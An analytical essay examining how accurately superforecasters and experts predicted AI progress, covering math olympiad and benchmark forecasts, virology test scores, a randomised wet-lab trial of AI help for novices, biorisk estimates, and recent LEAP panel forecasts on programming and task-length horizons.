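The Olympiad takes place once a year, so only three contests remained between October 2022, when forecasts closed, and the end of 2025. AI systems did not reach gold level at the first two. Shortly before the third, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reported that no system had yet achieved a score equivalent to gold. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought a gold-level score was possible that year because Google's AlphaProof system had already set a high baseline. The gold-level results followed in July 2025.

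The result therefore came at the last opportunity the forecast allowed. Minerva also arrived on the last possible day for the 2022 Hypermind forecast for MATH, and without it that forecast would have looked slightly high instead of terrible. A one-year delay would have helped the superforecasters much less. Someone who gives 2.3% to gold by 2025 is unlikely to give a large probability to gold by 2026, so gold in 2026 would still have been a surprise, though a smaller one.

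There is also some room for argument about whether the systems of 2025 met the question's terms. FRI labels its chart of the forecasts with the year in which AI will "win a gold medal", but describes the July 2025 event as "gold-level performance". An AI system can reach a gold-medal score without being an official contestant, so anyone who thought the question required an actual medal would have had reason to give a lower probability.

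Small differences in such conditions can change the answer. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) also requires the system to be open source, so a company that reached gold level with a private model would settle FRI's question but not this one. A forecaster with a single view of how good AI would become at mathematics could reasonably give the two questions quite different dates.

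FRI counted the July 2025 performances as the outcome, which is a sensible reading of what the forecasters were trying to predict. But the Olympiad question has the most extreme number in the table. Without it, the superforecasters' average rises from 9.7% to 12.2% and the experts' from 24.6% to 30.0%. Both remain well below 50%, so the finding that forecasters expected too little progress doesn't depend on this question.

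### Accuracy outside AI

On climate technology, by contrast, the forecasters expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

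The forecasters therefore had no general tendency to underestimate technology, which would have made them too pessimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture as well. But those are only two questions, and both concern industries that have to build expensive physical plants, whereas a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training one new model. That difference may explain why the forecasters underestimated progress in AI but not in these industries, though the tournament didn't test this.

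The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on all six technology questions described here. Their forecasts were more accurate on the four questions about AI but less accurate on the two about climate. Hadshar notes that experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters on most questions in the tournament.

The experts may have done better on AI because they knew more about it. They may also have done better because specialists in a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and AI happened to be the field where high expectations were correct. The AI experts were different people from the climate experts, so both explanations could be true. Six questions are too few to distinguish between them.

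Over all 38 questions, the two kinds of forecaster were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate group scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, about the distance from the median to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at around the 3rd percentile.

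This near-equality is compatible with the large gap on AI because the AI results in the table come from only four of the 38 questions. The others covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, where the superforecasters could make up for their worse forecasts on AI.

FRI also compared the participants with two mechanical forecasts that use no knowledge of the subject. The no-change forecast keeps the current value, and trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either forecast.

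FRI's explanation for this result is that many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur, or about slow-changing quantities that kept to their trends. If a question asks whether some unusual disaster will happen by 2024, the no-change forecast is that it won't, which will nearly always be right. A person who gives the disaster a 3% chance will score slightly worse than that forecast whenever the disaster doesn't happen, even if 3% is the correct probability.

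On the MATH benchmark, a no-change forecast made after Minerva would have been 50.3% for 2024, far below the experts' median of 80%. Extrapolating the trend would have erred in the other direction, because at the rate Steinhardt calculated in July 2022, 2.9 points a month, the score would have reached 100% before the end of 2023. So the no-change forecast's good record over 38 questions is no reason to use it for AI, and that record doesn't show that the no-change forecast beat the participants' forecasts of AI.

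Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. FRI found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median of a group's forecasts can cancel out errors when some people are too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error that most of the group shares. The superforecasters' median on MATH was below 80% because at least half of them had given a figure below 80%.

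## How did panels misjudge AI's progress on a virology test?

Underestimating AI progress is more dangerous in biology than on a mathematics benchmark. In its work on biology, FRI asked forecasters when AI would reach certain skills and how much more likely a deadly epidemic would then become. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median respondent expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a difficult test until after 2030. An AI system had already done so by the time the study came out in July 2025.

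### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. Each question describes an experimental problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Researchers tend to learn this from colleagues and their own failures, so textbooks are of limited help.

SecureBio's post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the non-profit developed the test. Sixty-eight virologists, with an average of almost six years of research experience, wrote more than 500 questions based on their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. It also excluded general molecular biology and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

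A virologist who specializes in one set of methods may know little about another, so SecureBio gave each expert questions matched to the areas they claimed to know best. About three dozen experts took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. To make the comparison fair, SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert received, and o3 beat 94% of them.

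An average of 22.1% is very low for people answering questions in their own specialities. The answer key records what several virologists agreed on, so the low average means that a virologist working alone often misses the consensus. SecureBio thinks the models do better because their training data contain the views of many specialists. If so, o3's advantage over a single virologist is much like the advantage of a panel's median over a single forecaster. The key may also contain some mistakes, since SecureBio found a few questions on which AI systems' answers consistently differed from it.

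### The panel and its forecasts

FRI recruited its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium in engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. The 22 generalists were superforecasters. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME magazine.

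The survey described thirteen scenarios in which language models had gained some capability relevant to biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that both groups did not expect particular capabilities that would raise the risk until 2030. Most experts gave dates between 2030 and 2040. For the VCT, participants forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists.

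A team is harder to beat than an individual because its members can pool what they know. If three virologists each know the answers to 22% of the questions, independently of one another, at least one of them will know the answer to about 53%. A team would score that much if it always recognised a correct answer when a member proposed it. Real teams would do worse, since members share gaps in their knowledge and the person who is right may lose the argument. But taking the best of five teams raises the standard again. A team is also a more realistic comparison, because virologists usually ask colleagues about a failed experiment.

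o3's lead over 94% of individual experts therefore didn't settle the forecasting question. FRI and SecureBio ran a further study to find out how well teams did, and concluded that o3, as of April 2025, could already match the best one. FRI was less sure about a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats, and said only that AI had "likely" reached it.

It is uncertain exactly when AI met the team standard. The forecasts were about when AI would outperform the best team, whereas FRI found that o3 matched it. In May 2026 the Hindustan Times described newer models, which scored 55% to 61%, as equal to teams of top virologists. That is hard to reconcile with o3 matching the best team at 43.8%, unless the teams answered a different selection of questions. But even if AI didn't match the best team until 2026, that was at least four years before the median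 respondent expected AI to surpass it.

### Did the panel misjudge the future or the present?

Part of the error was about models that already existed. The table shows how some of them compared with the individual experts.

| Model | Released | VCT score | Percentile among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Not given | Above the 50th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th |
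| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early 2025 | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th |

When the survey opened in December 2024, a model that could beat the median expert had been available for ten months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had gone further, covering 53% of the gap between the experts' average score of 22.1% and the 43.8% that o3 would reach in April 2025.

The panel had no published score because SecureBio did not release its results until April 2025. According to TIME, the forecasters did not know SecureBio was testing AI systems for this skill. Seth Donoughe, whose team ran those tests, also co-authored the forecasting study.

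Panel members could still have tried the models themselves, but virologists may rarely have done so. SecureBio asked some contributors to its benchmark whether a model that matched them on such problems would help their research. Almost all expected large gains in productivity, but all said they did not currently use language models in their work. They were not FRI's respondents, but they were from a similar profession and were asked at about the same time.

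FRI's recruitment may also have contributed to the error. It chose experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, which would help them judge how hard the test was for people, but would help much less with judging how quickly language models were improving. The superforecasters, who were not selected for knowledge of either subject, made a similar mistake.

A forecaster who knew in December 2024 that a public model beat three-quarters of specialists in their own areas would probably have given an earlier date than 2030. How much earlier is unknown, because FRI did not ask anyone who had that information. To get the date right, the forecaster would still have had to predict a ten-point rise in about six months and judge how far the best team was ahead of the average individual. So ignorance of what existing models could do probably explains much, but not all, of the error.

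This result differs from the MATH forecasts, where everyone could see the current score and the error was in predicting later progress. The virology forecasts are good evidence that specialists can be badly out of date about AI in their own field, but weaker evidence that they underestimate the speed of progress when they know what AI can currently do.

A median date also doesn't show how unlikely the panel thought an early result was. Suppose a forecaster's median is six years away, and she thinks the event has the same chance of happening each month if it hasn't happened yet. She then gives it about an 11% chance of happening in the first year and about 4% in the first four months. If it did happen that early, her forecast would be a serious miss, though on a single question it could be bad luck.

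The capability arrived earlier than the panel forecast, which was the only kind of error anyone could have observed by 2025. If the panel forecasts a capability for 2035 and it arrives in 2045, no one can confirm the mistake until 2035 has passed. Of the thirteen scenarios in FRI's survey, one clearly arrived early and another probably did. The remaining forecasts may still prove accurate or too optimistic about AI.

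### What the early result implied about risk

FRI asked its panel for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if AI systems achieved particular results in early 2026, and how much safeguards would reduce it.

| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the VCT | 1.5% |
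| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The mistaken date mattered because anyone planning around the panel's forecasts would have treated the fivefold increase in risk between the first two figures as a problem for the 2030s, with several years to prepare. By the panel's own reckoning, the condition for the higher figure was met within months. The superforecasters' risk estimates were similar.

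The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. When they imagined AI beating a team of virologists, they probably imagined a system from the 2030s, with many other abilities that would also help an attacker. On learning that o3 could do it, an expert could reasonably raise her estimate to 1.5% or conclude that the test was a poorer sign of danger than she had thought. TIME reported the result as experts predicting that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, which assumes the first response. FRI planned to survey the same people again to find out how they had responded.

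The figures in the table are also hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus would be a far greater change than answering written questions well, yet its median risk is slightly lower. The difference may only reflect noise in the answers, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, especially given Karger's warning about forecasts of very unlikely events.

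In the influenza scenario, the experts expected two safeguards to remove almost 90% of the added risk: protections against "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a legal requirement for DNA-synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. FRI also lists a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, so that users cannot download and modify them. The 0.4% figure is for the influenza scenario, and FRI's published summary gives no equivalent for the VCT.

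The United States had still not enacted the legal part of that package in June 2026. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies had asked Congress in an open letter to make screening compulsory. Many suppliers were already screening orders voluntarily.

Righetti (2025), a co-author of the study, also estimated the risk using a different method in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which considered only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. His model starts with the number of people at various levels of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, could avoid being stopped, and would want to try, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He put the annual risk at 0.15% without help from AI and 1.0% with it, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. Six experts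 and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

The proportional increase is close to the one in FRI's survey, but the two estimates aren't independent, because FRI helped run a survey for Righetti's report. His condition for the higher risk is also much more demanding, and no score on a written test could meet it. A randomised trial would have to find that AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza virus, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

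### What a written test leaves out

The VCT supplies a description of a laboratory problem and tests only the advice given in response. A person in a laboratory also has to notice the problem, describe it properly and carry out the advice by hand. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own AI model, therefore treats the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

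Even on the test itself, people using a model score lower than the model does alone. The Hindustan Times cites a February 2026 study by the research division of Scale AI, an American company, in which biology novices using language models scored 28%. That was better than the experts' average but about half what the latest models scored unaided. Some of the gap may exist because the novices used older models. The newspaper also reports a laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant help with the core tasks.

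SecureBio accepts that asking a good troubleshooting question already takes some expertise, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the same AI models can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems for which people most need an experienced adviser. This is a fair defence of the test's relevance, but it assumes beginners can tell good advice from bad, which the VCT doesn't test.

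Scores have kept rising since the survey. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's latest flagship model, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The model scored about the same on VCT-v2, a revised version of the test that is harder to pass by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. These figures exclude questions the model refused to answer and come from a version of the model with some biological safeguards switched off. They therefore overstate the help an ordinary user would get.

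The rise in scores has slowed, however. The best score listed by SecureBio climbed about 10 points in the six months before April 2025 and about 17 in the 19 months after. The Hindustan Times reported that the top models had already reached 61% by May 2026. Disputed answers in the key may be holding scores down, or the remaining questions may be harder.

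## Did forecasters also underestimate AI's help in a real laboratory?

Good written advice helps beginners only if they can carry it out. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research group in Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience do lab work. FRI asked superforecasters and experts to predict the result, and most expected the models to help much more than they did.

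### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had spent more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without any AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The models included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models.

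The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve, but they had to work out the methods and materials themselves. Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. For the last of these, participants made a virus that can't replicate on its own. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

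The table shows the success rates, most of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

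The last row was the trial's main measure. The difference there, five people in one group versus four in the other, is not statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure would have been with more successes. Other results also point to a small benefit. The group with AI finished cell culture about six days sooner, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers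 tracked.

### What the forecasters expected

FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report these median forecasts for the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
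|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

Most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do even without a model, so part of the error had nothing to do with AI. The virologists were furthest off. The overall median of 12% was not a bad forecast, because a true success rate of 12% would still produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. The virologists' 30% was far too high, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never seen it done. The trial's designers made a similar mistake, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they calculated how many participants they needed.

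The forecasts for the group with AI were much worse. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. Even at the 16% that superforecasters predicted, the chance would have been about one in 280.

The overall median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would add 15 percentage points to novices' success rate, or multiply it by 2.25. The superforecasters' medians imply 8 points and a doubling, and the virologists' imply 10 points and a multiple of only 1.3. The virologists, who expected novices to do well with or without AI, forecast the success rates least accurately, but their multiple was very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks in their pooled analysis.

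The trial is strong evidence against a gain of 15 percentage points but weaker evidence against a doubling, because doubling the internet group's 6.6% success rate would have meant only about five more successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The forecasters' overall medians imply that the odds would rise about 2.7 times. The trial might have missed an effect of that size, so the forecasters could have been roughly right about the multiple, though the pooled estimate makes a smaller effect more likely.

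### Were the superforecasters better than the experts?

The superforecasters' medians were closest to both outcomes, but the statistical evidence that they were better forecasters is weak. Parry and colleagues used t-tests to check whether the differences between groups could be due to chance. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts together gave p-values of 0.73 for the internet-only forecast and 0.24 for the forecast with AI, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.065. T-tests compare averages, so they can miss real differences when a few people give extreme answers, as they often do in forecasting surveys.

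Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing answers and checks how often a result holds. The order of the three groups, with superforecasters lowest and virologists highest, held in more than 75% of the samples. They call the order robust, which seems too strong because it may have failed in almost a quarter of the samples.

The evidence that the virologists did worse is somewhat stronger. FRI scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If all three groups had been equally accurate, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance of a top 15 without virologists. But FRI admits that the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and one trial can settle all 12 questions in the same direction.

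In FRI's 2022 tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities to rapid AI progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate. The experts again gave higher probabilities in this survey, but were less accurate as a result. We would expect this pattern if specialists simply tend to give higher numbers, though the tournament and the survey recruited different kinds of specialist.

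### Why this does not reverse the benchmark results

The errors in forecasting this trial don't cancel out the errors in the MATH and MMLU forecasts. Those forecasts were about how quickly AI would improve, whereas forecasters of this trial had to judge how useful existing models were to beginners in a laboratory. They did not have to predict any further progress, because FRI first heard about the trial in August 2025, the trial's final month. A forecaster could overrate the usefulness of existing models and still expect models to improve much too slowly.

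To predict a trial's result, forecasters also have to predict how its participants will behave, including how patient they are and how well they use an unfamiliar tool. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science studies that don't involve AI. The software developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI had helped them, even after using it.

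Between the second and eighth weeks in the laboratory, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it was helping less. Like the participants without AI, the forecasters were judging its help without having used it in the trial. They may also have been impressed by the VCT results, which SecureBio had published that April. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior researchers concludes that the risk from current AI in biology is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

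### From knowledge to hands-on success

Novices get much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Accuracy was about 5% without a model and over 17% with one, or about 3.5 times as high. The paper gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times, but this appears to be a ratio of odds. Both figures are well above the 1.4 in the laboratory. The exception was a test of long written answers on virology, where the two groups did about equally well.

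Anthropic's own studies showed a similar pattern. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a 2024 experiment on basic laboratory procedures found no evidence that Claude improved performance. In a later test, participants had two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, and those who used Claude 4 models scored higher than those who had only the internet. The second test used newer models, so the type of task may not be the only reason the results differed.

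One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. The participants may also have used the models badly, as four in ten never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

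The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice has little chance of noticing such errors, though an expert might.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to measure how much this mattered. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI transcripts for the cloning task, whose first step, choosing materials, can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 participants with AI as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made a final attempt that could have worked.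 The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more skilled than the others, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group.

Some of the failures came from errors in work that language models should be able to do, which changes what the forecasters got wrong. If hands-on skill had been the only obstacle, better models might not have helped much, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those errors.

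Some SecureBio scientists, including Mak, doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on this barrier, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the designers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. However, only 12% of that group succeeded at virus production, even with the materials and laboratory provided.

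The UK's AI Security Institute is also more worried than the trial's main result suggests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. It also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model. The protocol result fits the pattern of large gains on written work. The laboratory result is harder to interpret without a comparison group, since five of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks without AI.

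### How the forecasters revised their views

Three months after the first survey, FRI told the forecasters the results and asked them again about the risk of a major disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028. The question covered any outbreak, whether from an accident or an attack, that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

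This small revision is reasonable even after such a surprising result, because novices working alone are only one possible source of an outbreak, and the trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists or whether it prevents or causes accidents. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters made much larger cuts to their estimates of how many novices could complete the full process of recovering a virus.

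The forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Williams and colleagues reported that experts on FRI's earlier panel had put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT, a written test. FRI considered that condition met by the time of the later survey, but the new panel's initial estimate was still 0.3%. The panels had different members and answered slightly different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people worry less about a benchmark result once it has happened than they expected to.

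The median forecast for repeats of the trial was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, that would be about five people in 2026 and eight in 2030, compared with four in 2025. A forecaster who had expected 27% in 2025 and now expects 11% in 2030 has revised her forecast a great deal because of one trial with nine successes. The trial justified a large cut to the 2025 figure, but it provided almost no information about how quickly the models would improve.

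No one appears to have published a completed repeat of the 2025 trial by November 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from that September, still relied on that trial for its evidence on laboratory work. Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage and that it has finished only a small study in which novices wrote plans without carrying them out. METR's post proposes a new trial every six months, but the first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

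Until someone repeats it, the evidence about newer models is indirect and mixed. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratories' actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give.

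## Has the pattern continued in forecasts made since 2025?

The XPT's evidence on AI comes from four questions that participants answered in 2022. In June 2025 FRI began a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same people five or six new questions about AI roughly every month. Many of these questions run to 2030 or 2040, but AI systems have already passed several of the panel's median forecasts, in some cases years early.

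### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also take part. LEAP has far more AI experts than the XPT did, so it measures expert opinion much more reliably.

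FRI invited the experts for their standing, for example as highly cited researchers or contributors to leading models. It drew on a list of about 4,000 people, and fewer than one in ten took part. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the invitees, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of the invitees. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences did not meaningfully change the results.

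Experts earn about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, or roughly eight minutes per question, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes. LEAP has more forecasters than XPT did, but they spend far less time on their forecasts.

On numerical questions, panelists usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and FRI reports the median of each. Without a 95th percentile, it is hard to know whether the panel considered a surprising result mildly unlikely or almost impossible.

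### A flawed question about rapid progress

FRI at first misread the answers to one early question as probabilities. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. FRI asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality. But in the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario being the closest match.

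But a share of votes is not a probability, and forecasters with very different views of the future can predict the same share. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate will answer 23% if she expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another will also answer 23% if he thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will agree it was rapid, and that otherwise nobody will.

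Readers pointed this out soon after the report appeared in November 2025, and FRI corrected it. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That figure can't be scored as a probability of rapid progress or compared with such probabilities from other surveys. LEAP later asked when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert's answer was 2050. That question also depends on panelists' opinions, but it is about a definite event. The forecasts below are about outcomes outside the panel, so they don't have this flaw.

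### Hard programming problems

LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, included a question on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median expert's 2030 forecast about five years early.

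A comment under FRI's post makes the jump look less dramatic. The hard set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When FRI asked the question, the best four models had solved one each, or 6.7%. Together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total AI systems had already solved.

Luck can also matter a lot on such a short test. A model that solves 14% of problems like these in the long run would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, at least one would do that well about 39% of the time. The benchmark's problems also change, and models may do worse on later sets than on the one GPT-5.2 was scored on, from the third quarter of 2025. But FRI's question counts the best score on any set, so a later, harder set can't lower the answer.

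These are good reasons not to conclude that AI had become five times better at programming, but they do little to excuse the forecast. A forecaster who knows that the best of many scores will count should allow for a lucky one. The median expert forecast a score of 14%, or about two problems out of 15, which is one more than the best models had already solved. The expert therefore predicted little more than a quarter of the rise to 33%.

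The final answer may be higher still. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, checked its forecasts against results. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. He may have used a different problem set or a later model. The Forecasting Research Institute has said only that the question will resolve at 33% or more, and it can't settle the exact figure before the end of 2026.

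Some panelists gave forecasts much higher than the median. Todd's forecast for 2026 was 23%, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

### The length of task AI can complete

The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's time horizons, which measure AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. METR estimates how long a set of software tasks takes skilled people, has an AI system attempt them, and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that curve falls to 80%. A system with a three-hour horizon succeeds about four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though it may finish them much faster.

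The longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The table gives the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

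On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year but slightly below the other two medians, so it did not yet show that those were too low. But within three weeks of the survey's opening, the horizon had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by December.

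METR must have tested Mythos before publishing the result, so some of the progress panelists were trying to predict had probably already happened, as with GPT-4's MMLU score during the XPT.

The experts' median for 2026 implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours by about September 2027, yet the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. The two medians can come from different people, so they don't have to be consistent, but they suggest that many experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on both questions, the reverse of the pattern in the XPT.

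Todd forecast 6 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every four months. In late October he thought this was on track. If he is right, all three medians for 2026 will be far too low, but we won't know until the year ends.

These numbers come from software tasks whose results METR can check, and such tasks tend to be tidier than ordinary work. So an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a programmer's full day of work. Long horizons are also harder to estimate, because there are fewer long tasks to test a model on.

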